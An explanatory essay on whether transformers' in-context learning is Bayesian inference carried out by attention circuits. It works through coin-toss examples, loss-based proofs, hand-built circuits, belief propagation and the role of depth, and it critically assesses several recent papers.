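# Do transformers learn in context through attention circuits that perform Bayesian inference?

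## The claim and the background it needs

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with two finished lines, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and OpenAI did not explicitly train GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples. In a biography, "Marie Curie was" could just as well continue with her profession, but the two finished lines make a nationality much more likely.

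One explanation is that the model performs Bayesian inference. On this account, the model learns a range of possible tasks during training, and the examples in the prompt make some of those tasks more probable than others. The model then averages the predictions for each task, weighted by the task's probability. A more specific version is that attention performs this inference. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers have built attention circuits by hand that provably do this kind of inference. Whether trained models contain anything similar is an empirical question, and answering it requires some probability theory and some knowledge of how transformers work internally.

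### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.3. An observer sees the results of the tosses but doesn't know which coin was picked. The coin's identity is the latent task, the unobserved rule that generated the sequence. The observer's prior, the probabilities of the possible latent tasks before any toss, is 0.5 for each coin.

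The first three tosses come up heads, heads, tails. Coin A produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and coin B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(A, given heads, heads, tails) = (0.5 × 0.128) / (0.5 × 0.128 + 0.5 × 0.063) = 0.670

This is the posterior probability of coin A, and coin B has the remaining 0.330. To predict the next toss, the observer averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which gives 0.670 × 0.8 + 0.330 × 0.3 = 0.635. The resulting distribution over the next outcome is called the posterior predictive.

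It often helps to express the posterior as log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add. The log-odds of A against B are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(0.128 / 0.063) = 0.709. Each head adds ln(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.981 and each tail adds ln(0.2 / 0.7) = −1.253, so two heads and a tail give 0.709 in any order.

| Tosses so far | Log-odds of A | Posterior for A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
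|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| heads | 0.981 | 0.727 | 0.664 |
| heads, heads | 1.962 | 0.877 | 0.738 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.709 | 0.670 | 0.635 |

The order of the tosses does not matter here, so the numbers of heads and tails contain all the information the tosses give about the coin. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The forecast also depends on the prior. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks on coins whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For these coins, the Bayesian forecast is Laplace's rule, which divides the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two. After heads, heads, tails it gives 3/5, or 0.6, while the two-coin prior gives 0.635. A predictor is therefore Bayesian only relative to a particular set of tasks and a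 prior over them.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single tosses in the coin example. At each position the network maintains a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token, usually with information about its position. The network then applies a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Every head and MLP takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the current position into one score per possible next token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

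An attention head also uses a softmax, in this case to set how much each position contributes to its output. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) likens this to a key-value memory over the context, in which the match between query and key controls what the head retrieves.

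In the coin example, a head could give equal weight to the three tosses, with a value of 0.981 for heads and −1.253 for tails. Its output would be 0.236, the average evidence per toss. Multiplying by three recovers the log-odds of 0.709, but the head alone does not provide the number of tosses. If the same three tosses were repeated, the average would still be 0.236, while the correct log-odds would double to 1.418 and the posterior would rise to 0.805. Any attention circuit that adds up evidence must therefore also get the number of observations, for instance from positional information.

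MLPs act on each position separately, so they cannot bring in information from earlier tokens, but they can apply nonlinear functions to what the attention heads have gathered. One such function converts log-odds of 0.709 into a probability of 0.670. The softmax can also do this conversion. Applied to the logarithms of 0.128 and 0.063, it returns 0.670 and 0.330. A circuit is a specified set of such components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. An example would be a head that averages the evidence, joined to an MLP that rescales the average and converts it into a forecast.

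### Why training favours the posterior predictive

Developers train language models to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When the training sequences come from a mixture of tasks, one can derive the best possible predictor with a short argument.

Take any opening stretch of a sequence, x. Among the training sequences that begin with x, each task accounts for a share equal to its posterior probability given x. The true probability of next token y after x, written p(y), is therefore the average of the tasks' predictions under the posterior, which is the posterior predictive. Now let q(y) be the probability that some predictor gives to y after x. Its expected loss splits into two sums over all possible tokens:

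Σ p(y) log [1 / q(y)] = Σ p(y) log [1 / p(y)] + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum on the right does not depend on the predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) from p to q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, and it is zero only if q equals p. So the expected loss after x is smallest when the predictor outputs the posterior predictive. The same holds after every x that occurs in training, which completes the proof.

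After heads, heads, tails, a predictor that gives 0.635 as the probability of heads has an expected loss of 0.656. One that assumes the coin is A, because A is more likely, and outputs 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.729. Over many training sequences, that difference pushes a network towards weighting each coin's prediction by how probable that coin is given the flips so far.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) developed this view for networks with memory that are trained on many tasks. It described such training as a way to turn a hard sequential inference problem into a regression problem. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) put this idea to practical use. The posterior predictive is impossible to calculate exactly for most priors, but a transformer trained on samples from the prior will approximate it.

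The proof describes an ideal that real training can fall short of. Genewein and colleagues point out that the network has to be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor and that training has to converge. Even a network that comes very close to the minimum loss can respond to unusual prompts in a non-Bayesian way, because openings that are rare in training contribute little to the average loss and openings that never occur contribute nothing.

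The argument applies however the predictor computes q, whether it is a transformer, a recurrent network or a lookup table. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, describe their version of the theorem as "architecture-agnostic". In one experiment, they trained several kinds of network to infer a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols from examples, and compared the uncertainty in each network's predictions with the exact Bayesian value. The average error was 0.007 bits for a transformer, 0.009 bits for an LSTM (a recurrent network that passes a fixed-size memory from one token to the next) and 0.010 bits for Mamba, a more recent design. Neither the LSTM nor Mamba uses attention, so near-Bayesian predictions on this task are not evidence for any attention circuit.

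The word "posterior" can also mislead, because in the field of Bayesian neural networks it usually refers to a distribution over the network's weights. Here it refers to a distribution over latent tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues stress. A trained transformer has one set of weights, which stays fixed while it reads the three tosses. Only its activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, can reflect the rise in coin A's probability from 0.5 to 0.670.

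### In-context learning as inference of a latent concept

In the coin example, the test sequences come from the same source as the training sequences, but prompts for a language model usually do not. Biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie goes from "German" straight to another person's name. Xie and colleagues asked whether Bayesian inference could explain in-context learning despite this mismatch.

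They model pretraining as a mixture of hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from step to step according to fixed transition probabilities, and each state emits a token. To generate a document, one draws a latent concept, which determines the transition probabilities, and then generates all the tokens under that concept. The concept has the same role as the identity of the coin. It could be, for example, the typical order of facts in a biography. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept, because the concept affects what comes next throughout the document.

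A prompt in this setting consists of several examples, generated independently under one concept and separated by a delimiter token such as a line break. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so its answer is by definition the posterior predictive. The remaining question is whether the posterior concentrates on the concept that generated the prompt.

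Their argument compares the probability of the whole prompt under some other concept with its probability under the correct one. In the coin example, if coin A is in use, the log-odds in its favour grow by an average of 0.534 per toss (0.8 × 0.981 − 0.2 × 1.253), so the posterior for coin B shrinks exponentially as the tosses accumulate. Evidence for the correct concept accumulates in the same way, but each example in the prompt also adds some misleading evidence from the unnatural jump at the delimiter and from the way the example starts. The theorem therefore requires the correct concept to be distinguishable, which means that for every other concept, the expected evidence against it in one example (a sum of KL divergences over the example's tokens) must exceed a bound on the error that the mismatch introduces. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet because they contain more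 ordinary text for each jump.

Several other assumptions support the result:

- Only certain hidden states produce the delimiter, they always produce it, and no other concept makes it much more likely than the correct one does.
- The way in which prompt examples begin is close to what normally follows a delimiter in pretraining.
- The prompt's concept belongs to the family that the model saw in pretraining.
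- Under the correct concept every transition between hidden states has some minimum probability, every token is possible, and the prior rules out no concept in the family.

Under these conditions, the answer the model ranks as most likely converges to the one that is actually most likely as the number of examples goes to infinity. This result does not guarantee that the model's probabilities are right, or show how quickly the answer improves over the handful of examples in a typical prompt. If some concepts are too similar to tell apart, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker bound under further conditions, in which the excess error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

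To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created a small synthetic dataset called GINC, with about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents, drawn from five equally likely concepts. Each hidden state combines an entity, which changes slowly, with a property, which changes quickly, just as a text can stay on Einstein while moving from his name to his nationality. The concept determines how properties follow one another. They trained transformers and LSTMs on this data and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When the training data contained a single concept, more examples did not help. In-context learning also failed when the models were trained on random transitions or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training family.

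These controls make a good case that the mixture of concepts produces the effect. They do not single out attention, because the LSTMs did better than the transformers. The following accuracies are for prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
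| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may have an advantage because they resemble hidden Markov models. This resemblance cannot fully explain the advantage, since the LSTM that Agarwal and colleagues trained on another hidden Markov task had an average error of 0.411 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer. Their task used a new hidden Markov model for every sequence and gave its parameters in a header, whereas GINC uses five fixed models that a network can store in its weights during training.

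The table also shows a limit of the loss argument, because models that fit the training distribution about equally well can still behave differently on prompts, which are improbable under that distribution. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer transformer and the LSTM had almost the same loss on held-out documents (1.33 and 1.35), but they were almost 15 percentage points apart on prompts.

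It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real language models. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-3 completed passages more accurately when the five examples in its prompt were longer, which fits the theory, but the difference was small (70.7% against 69.8%). Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, notes that the theorem does not establish Bayesian inference for arbitrary natural-language prompts. The theorem also does not describe a mechanism, and Xie and colleagues themselves write of learning that results from Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm".

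### Three claims to keep apart

Researchers who call a transformer Bayesian may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that its predictions match the posterior predictive, so after heads, heads, tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.635. A stronger claim is that its activations encode the posterior, so that some simple readout of the residual stream returns 0.670. The strongest is that a known circuit computes this posterior and causes the predictions. Researchers could then name the heads and MLPs that weigh the evidence and show that intervening on them changes the predictions in the expected way.

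Researchers can test the claim about predictions very precisely when they control the training data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differ by 2.290 bits. But Feder and Urbanke caution that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

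One reason is that different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. Suppose there is also a coin C that lands heads with probability 0.55. An observer who is certain the coin is C and an observer who is evenly split between A and B both give heads a probability of 0.55. This cannot happen with A and B alone, because each forecast then corresponds to exactly one posterior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) constructs a similar case for linear regression, in which two priors lead to differently shaped posteriors with the same mean, and hence the same point prediction.

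The two observers' predictions would differ after another toss, so longer sequences of predictions are more informative than a single one. Aswadi and colleagues therefore sample long continuations from a trained model and work out which posterior they imply. This posterior describes the model's behaviour, but it need not be present in the activations in a readily usable form, because a network can produce the right forecasts in another way. For coins, Feder and Urbanke observe that a network need only count heads and tails and learn a map from counts to forecasts, without ever representing the probability of any coin.

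Finding a posterior in the activations would not settle the question either. In the two-coin example, the log-odds are 0.981 times the number of heads minus 1.253 times the number of tails, so a linear readout would recover them from a network that stores only the two counts, even if no later component combines them that way.

The network may also store a posterior without using it. Wu gives a minimal construction with two systems that start from the same prior, update in the same way and store the same posterior. Both report that posterior correctly when queried. On a further classification task, one uses the stored value and is always right, while the other does not use it and fails whenever the hidden variable equals one. Similarly, a transformer could have 0.670 readable from one part of the residual stream while a separate path computes the forecast of 0.635 from the counts. Overwriting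 the 0.670 with 0.9 would then leave the forecast unchanged.

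## Hand-built circuits that weigh a finite set of hypotheses

When the possible tasks form a short, fixed list, a transformer can store all of them in its weights and compute the posterior directly. The circuit follows Bayes' rule almost term by term. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes the rule in a logarithmic form that makes this easy to see. For each hypothesis h, after n tokens:

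log posterior of h = log prior of h + Σ log P(token i, given h and the earlier tokens) − constant

Each token contributes one number per hypothesis, and these numbers are added together. The prior is counted once. The constant is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posterior sum to one.

### The circuit step by step

In the two-coin example, where coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.3, a transformer can process the tosses in six steps:

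1. The embedding gives each token a vector with one coordinate per hypothesis. Each coordinate contains the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to that token.
2. An attention head whose query weights are all zero gives every position the same score, so it outputs the plain average of these vectors.
3. An MLP multiplies the average by the number of tokens, which turns it back into a sum.
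4. A bias term adds the logarithm of the prior.
5. A softmax over the hypotheses turns the result into the posterior.
6. A matrix with each hypothesis's next-token distribution as a column turns the posterior into the posterior predictive.

After heads, heads, tails, the circuit computes the following values:

| Quantity | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of heads | −0.223 | −1.204 |
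| Log-likelihood of tails | −1.609 | −0.357 |
| Average over the three tosses | −0.685 | −0.922 |
| Average multiplied by three | −2.056 | −2.765 |
| With the log prior added | −2.749 | −3.458 |
| Posterior | 0.670 | 0.330 |

The last step gives the correct forecast for heads, 0.635.

A standard transformer has softmaxes in its attention heads and at its output, but none that acts on the coordinates of the residual stream between layers. An MLP therefore has to compute the softmax in step 5. This is simple with two hypotheses, because the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, which converts log-odds into a probability. A large enough MLP can approximate the softmax for more hypotheses.

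The same design works when each token's probability depends on the token before it. A head in an earlier layer copies the previous token to the current position, and an MLP looks up the log-probability of the pair under each hypothesis. This lookup has to be nonlinear because the log-probability of a pair is generally not a sum of separate terms for the two tokens. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced a circuit in a small trained transformer. The circuit encodes pairs, pools them and decodes the result.

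### Averages where Bayes' rule has sums

The circuit fails without the multiplication in step 3. The softmax would receive −0.685 and −0.922, which differ by 0.236 instead of the correct log-odds of 0.709. The posterior for coin A would then be 0.559 instead of 0.670, and the forecast for heads would be 0.579 instead of 0.635.

More tosses do not fix the error. If the coin is A, the average evidence per toss settles at 0.534, so the uncorrected posterior approaches 0.630 instead of 1. A fixed multiplier only works if every prompt has the same length. A circuit that always multiplies the average by three is right after three tosses, but after a single head it counts that toss three times and gives coin A a posterior of 0.950 instead of 0.727.

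Under Chedid's general test, a summary of the context isn't good enough for prediction if two contexts have the same summary but different correct forecasts. The average fails because repeating the sequence heads, heads, tails leaves it unchanged but raises the correct forecast for heads from 0.635 to 0.702.

The MLP could get the length from positional information or from a start token, a fixed token at the beginning of every prompt. Suppose the start token's vector has a 1 in an extra coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and all other tokens have a 0 in that coordinate. After three tosses, uniform attention covers four positions, so the head outputs 1/4 in the extra coordinate and a quarter of the summed log-likelihoods in the others. For coin A, dividing the head's output of −0.514 by 0.25 recovers the total of −2.056. An ordinary MLP can only approximate this division over a limited range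 of lengths, so a circuit that works on short prompts may fail on much longer ones.

The prior, by contrast, must count only once, however many tokens there are. Suppose coin B has a prior probability of 0.9. After heads, heads, tails, the correct posterior for coin A is 0.184. If a designer put the log prior into every token's vector, the circuit would count it three times and return 0.003.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

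A second difficulty is producing the circuit's output. A transformer's final softmax turns scores, called logits, into probabilities. For the softmax to return 0.635 for heads and 0.365 for tails, the circuit has to supply the logarithms of these numbers, up to a shared constant, so it must average the coins' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The circuit needs a nonlinear step between the posterior and the output. A simpler design would use only a linear map, but any linear map that gives the right forecast when the posterior puts all its weight on coin A, and also when it puts all its weight on coin B, must average the coins' logits in between, rather than their probabilities. Coin A's log-odds for heads are 1.386 and coin B's are −0.847. Their average, weighted by the posterior, is 0.650, which corresponds to a probability of 0.657.

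In this case the mistake adds only about 0.001 to the expected log loss, so training would only weakly discourage it. The added loss is much larger when a likely hypothesis gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under another hypothesis. Chedid gives an example in which a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.95 gives a token zero probability, while the alternative gives it 0.8. The correct forecast is 0.04, all of it from the unlikely hypothesis. If the first hypothesis instead gave the token a probability of 0.001, and there were only two possible tokens, the correct forecast would be 0.041, but averaging the logits would give 0.0015.

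Chedid describes the general problem as the difference between predicting from an average and averaging predictions. The two agree when the vectors being averaged are next-token distributions, as in step 6. Chedid also splits the expected excess loss into a part due to information missing from the representation and a part due to error in the readout. The missing prompt length contributes to the first part, and only another source of information can fix it. Averaging logits is a readout error, which a better MLP would remove.

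### Posteriors over tasks and over positions

The circuit stores its posterior in the residual stream, at the position of the latest toss. Its attention weights contain no information about the coin. They are one third each after heads, heads, tails, and also after three tails, when the posterior for coin A is only 0.023.

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, like the probabilities in a posterior, but they range over positions in the prompt. The number of positions grows with every toss, while the number of coins stays at two. Attention weights can be a posterior only when the hypotheses concern which position matters. Chedid gives the example "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling", where "it" could refer to the sample or the refrigerator, and each hypothesis corresponds to a position. A designer could put the coins in this form by adding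 one position to the prompt for each coin, so that choosing a position means choosing a coin.

Chedid works out when the weights equal a posterior of this kind, building on a construction by Gabbur and colleagues. Suppose that exactly one accessible position j is the source of the relevant information, with a prior probability π for each position. Suppose also that the query q is a noisy copy of the source's key k, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. Bayes' rule then gives a softmax over positions with the score

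q·k / σ² − |k|² / (2σ²) + log π

Standard attention divides the dot product q·k by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The weights therefore match the posterior if σ² equals √d and the last two terms add up to the same number for every position. The second condition holds, for example, when the keys have equal length and the prior is uniform. Otherwise, the prior must be proportional to exp(|k|² / 2σ²).

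This proof is valid, but we learn little from it about any particular transformer, because a prior of the required form exists for any set of keys. The attention weights of every head, even one with random parameters, are therefore the exact posterior under some probabilistic model. They are the right posterior only if that model describes the data. With 64-dimensional keys, for example, the required prior makes a position whose key has a squared length of 80 about 2.7 times as likely to be the source as one whose key has a squared length of 64. Someone would have to check that such positions are in fact relevant that much more often. Chedid does not claim that they are, and warns that the resemblance between the two formulas does not by itself make attention weights posterior probabilities.

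Attention weights may be a correct posterior and still have no effect on the prediction. Moving weight from one position to another changes the head's output in proportion to the difference between the two positions' value vectors, so if those vectors are equal, the output stays the same.

### Does softmax attention perform Bayesian averaging?

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the broader claim that in-context learning implements Bayesian model averaging (predicting with the posterior predictive) and that attention encodes this procedure. They support each part with a separate proof, and the proofs differ a good deal in strength.

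The proof about in-context learning assumes a model that fits the pretraining distribution perfectly, and shows that the model's output is the posterior predictive distribution. It covers a wider class of tasks than the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it only concerns the model's predictions.

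With K equally likely hypotheses and n examples, the model's average log loss exceeds that of the best single hypothesis, chosen in hindsight, by at most ln(K)/n. This is because the probability the model gives to the whole sequence is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, which is at least 1/K times the largest of them. For heads, heads, tails, the average is 0.0955 and the largest is 0.128, so the excess loss is 0.098 per toss, below the bound of ln(2)/3, or about 0.231.

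For the proof about attention, Zhang and colleagues replace the list of hypotheses with a continuous unknown. Each value vector is an unknown matrix times features of the key, plus Gaussian noise, and the prior over the matrix is also Gaussian. The exact Bayesian prediction then resembles attention, because it combines the past values according to how similar their keys are to the query. But the Bayesian formula normalises with the inverse of a matrix of similarities between the keys, whereas attention uses a softmax. The inverse corrects for overlap between examples, so two nearly identical examples share the weight, while softmax attention gives each of them full weight. The exact result therefore holds for a modified attention mechanism that standard transformers do not have.

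Zhang and colleagues connect this mechanism to ordinary attention by proving that the two agree up to a constant factor as the prompt becomes infinitely long. They assume that the key-value pairs are independent draws from one distribution, that keys, values and queries have length one, and that a Gaussian function measures the similarity between keys. They conclude that softmax attention "approximately encodes BMA" (Bayesian model averaging). The theorem does not bound the error for a prompt of any given length, and later layers would have to correct the constant factor. The limit also leaves out the most distinctive part of Bayesian inference, its behavior when data are scarce, because the prior no longer affects the answer when examples are unlimited.

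### Belief propagation

A task can also consist of many linked propositions that are each true or false. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) builds a transformer for this case that runs belief propagation, a standard algorithm for computing posteriors on a graph. Each node is a proposition, and links connect propositions that bear directly on each other. In each round, every node collects its neighbours' current beliefs and updates its own. Suppose a node starts at even odds and receives independent messages of 0.8 and 0.4 from two neighbours. Their log-odds, 1.386 and −0.405, add up to 0.981, so the new belief is 0.727.

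In Coppola's construction, each node is a token. The token's vector contains the node's belief, a description of its links, its own index number and a neighbour's. Two attention heads each fetch one neighbour's belief and write it to a separate coordinate of the residual stream. The MLP then adds the log-odds of the two beliefs and applies a sigmoid. One transformer layer carries out one round of the algorithm.

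This design avoids the averaging problem because each head retrieves a single value and the MLP does the addition. But it needs more depth, since combining k pieces of evidence two at a time takes about log₂ k layers. If the graph has no loops, enough rounds produce the exact posterior for every node. With loops, belief propagation is only approximate and may not converge. In a test that involved no transformer, Coppola ran the algorithm on 500 small random graphs with loops. It always converged, with average errors below 0.004.

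Coppola reports that the proofs have passed Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe a standard transformer. Two details of the construction, as the paper describes it, raise doubts on this point:

- **The MLP.** The update requires an MLP that takes the log-odds of its inputs before adding them. The feed-forward formula that Coppola gives for the transformer does not include this operation.
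- **The lookup.** A head is supposed to find a neighbour by multiplying one number from the query token by one number from each candidate. With positive index numbers, this product is largest for the candidate with the highest index, whether or not it matches. A working lookup would need at least two coordinates per index, such as a point on a circle. Even then, a softmax fetches exactly one value only in the limit of infinitely large scores.

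These problems can be fixed, because an ordinary MLP can approximate log-odds and a better index code can do the matching. But a standard transformer would still only approximate the algorithm.

Coppola's most ambitious claim is that every sigmoid transformer performs belief propagation, whatever its weights. The proof constructs a graph from the network, with positions as nodes, attention weights as links and MLP weights as the update rule, so that the network's computation counts as belief propagation on this graph by construction. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and argues that its value lies in showing that two computations people had described separately are the same. However, the result holds equally for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show what training produces. The theorem also doesn't connect the nodes to the tasks that generated the data or show that the resulting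 beliefs are correct, so it is not evidence that trained transformers infer their tasks.

A converse theorem states that a sigmoid transformer that produces exact posteriors for all inputs must have the weights of the construction. This would be strong evidence about mechanism if it applied to ordinary networks, but it depends on the restricted form of the MLP. Coppola also trained a standard two-layer transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random two-variable graphs. On 2,000 new graphs, its outputs differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average. Coppola presents this as confirmation that training finds the belief propagation weights, but the reported comparison covers only outputs. The trained network also used ReLU units instead of sigmoids, and Coppola acknowledges that the internals of such a network need not match the quantities in the proof.

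The construction is still useful because it predicts specific patterns in the weights. The query and key matrices should each depend on a single direction of the residual stream, the value matrices should copy one direction into another, and the MLPs should add log-odds. In Coppola's matrices, these directions are individual coordinates. Training is unlikely to align them with coordinates, so researchers would do better to look for rank-one matrices than for matrices with a single nonzero entry.

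### Pooling over several layers

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* generalises the pooled circuit from the coin example. The circuit can average any embedding of the tokens, not just log-likelihoods, as long as the average retains the relevant information about the task. A decoder can then form a posterior from that average. The theory assumes that the tokens are independent once the task is fixed, that attention pools without a softmax and that each layer can pass on only a limited number of values. The paper then compares a deep network with a one-layer network that can pass on the same total number of values.

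The advantage of a deep network is that it can use what it has already pooled to decide what to pool next. This does not help in regression tasks with a Gaussian prior, because the uncertainty left after a measurement does not depend on the result. A single layer can therefore make all the best measurements at once.

Depth does help with a finite set of hypotheses arranged as a tree. The main example has 256 possible tasks, one for each leaf of a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each task is a regression vector with 255 coordinates, one per branching point, and only the eight coordinates on the path to its leaf are nonzero. The sign of each nonzero coordinate gives the direction the path takes at that branching point. A deep network that pools one value per layer can first measure the coordinate at the root. Its sign eliminates half of the tasks, so the next layer can measure the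 coordinate at the top branching point of the remaining half.

A one-layer network has to choose all its measurements before it has any of these results. It can measure all the branching points on a level together, but this dilutes the signal. According to the theory, noise would hide the path beyond about 2.8 levels, compared with about 5.6 levels for the layer-by-layer search.

Experiments with trained networks largely agreed with the theory. Deep and shallow networks did about equally well with the Gaussian prior. With the tree, the deep network beat the best one-layer strategy that the researchers could compute, although it did not match the ideal layer-by-layer search. The researchers also replaced the key matrices the network computed for one task with those it had computed for another. The loss rose most when the two tasks' paths separated near the root and the replacement began in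 an early layer. This is good evidence that early results determine what later layers pool. The main experiments used a specially designed architecture, but the researchers repeated the key-matrix replacement on a more conventional linear-attention transformer. Depth also helped with softmax attention.

The evidence that the network represents a posterior is weaker. In the theory, the posterior describes what an optimal decoder could infer from the pooled values. The trained MLPs could produce good predictions without representing the probabilities of the 256 tasks.

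### Many circuits for one function

An existence proof shows that a transformer can represent a computation. The coin circuit, for example, shows that attention can accumulate evidence even though it only averages. But the proof does not show that training produces this circuit, and other circuits compute the same function.

Because averaging is linear, a network can also apply the log-likelihoods after averaging. It can represent heads as (1, 0) and tails as (0, 1), average these to get (2/3, 1/3), and then multiply by the table of log-likelihoods. For coin A, this gives 2/3 × (−0.223) + 1/3 × (−1.609) = −0.685, the same as before. The attention head now computes the frequencies of heads and tails, so a researcher who searched its value vectors for log-likelihoods would not find them. The head also averages fewer numbers when there are many hypotheses, for example two instead of 1,000 for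 1,000 possible coins. As Feder and Urbanke note, a network could also compute forecasts directly from the counts, without computing a posterior.

Even a single circuit can be built with different sets of weights. If a designer doubles all the query weights of a head and halves all its key weights, every attention score stays the same.

Gibson and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a minimal model trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous one. At certain sizes, a circuit that pools pairs of tokens can generalise to new sequences as well as a statistical induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and averages the tokens that followed them.

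## Hand-built circuits that estimate an unknown quantity

If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, a circuit can't store a list of every possible bias. But for some priors, it can compute the correct forecast from a few running totals, such as the numbers of heads and tails.

### A coin with unknown bias

Suppose that every bias θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that the tosses so far have produced h heads and t tails. A coin with bias θ produces this sequence with probability θ^h (1 − θ)^t. The forecast is the average of θ over all biases, weighted by this probability:

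P(heads next) = ∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^t dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With whole-number exponents a and b, an integral of this kind equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Most of the factors cancel, which leaves Laplace's rule:

P(heads next) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After heads, heads, tails, this gives 3/5, which is the frequency of heads with two imaginary tosses added, one head and one tail. Statisticians call such additions pseudo-counts.

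One attention head can compute this forecast exactly if the prompt begins with a start token. The head's value is 1 for heads, 0 for tails and 0.5 for the start token. Its attention logit, the score before the softmax, is 0 for each toss and ln 2 for the start token. Because the softmax exponentiates these logits, the start token counts as much as two tosses:

| Token | Logit | Exponentiated logit | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
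|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.693 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| heads | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| heads | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| tails | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.6. For h heads in n tosses, the attention head outputs (2 × 0.5 + h) / (2 + n), which is Laplace's rule at every prompt length. The circuit for two known coins needed an MLP to multiply an average by the number of tosses. Here the softmax denominator accounts for the number of tosses, and the weight on the start token falls from 1 before the first toss to 0.4 after three tosses and 0.02 after 98.

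The start token can also supply other priors. Its logit determines how many tosses the prior counts as, and its value is the prior mean. With a logit of ln 10 and a value of 0.8, the prior counts as eight heads and two tails, and the forecast after heads, heads, tails becomes 10/13, or 0.769. These priors form the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ.

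The attention head alone cannot handle priors outside this family. After a long run of heads, its forecast approaches 1, whereas an observer who knows that the coin is either A or B never forecasts above 0.8. But as Feder and Urbanke note, a network can recover the number of observations from the attention weight on the start token. In the example, a weight of 0.4 implies 2/0.4 − 2 = 3 tosses. Given this number and the share of tosses that landed heads, an MLP could compute the two-coin forecast.

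The prior also determines which totals the circuit needs. Chedid considers two coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, for which the forecast depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. The forecast probability of heads is 0.68 both after one head and after two heads and a tail. Under the uniform prior, the forecasts are 0.667 and 0.6, so a circuit that kept only the difference would get at least one of them wrong.

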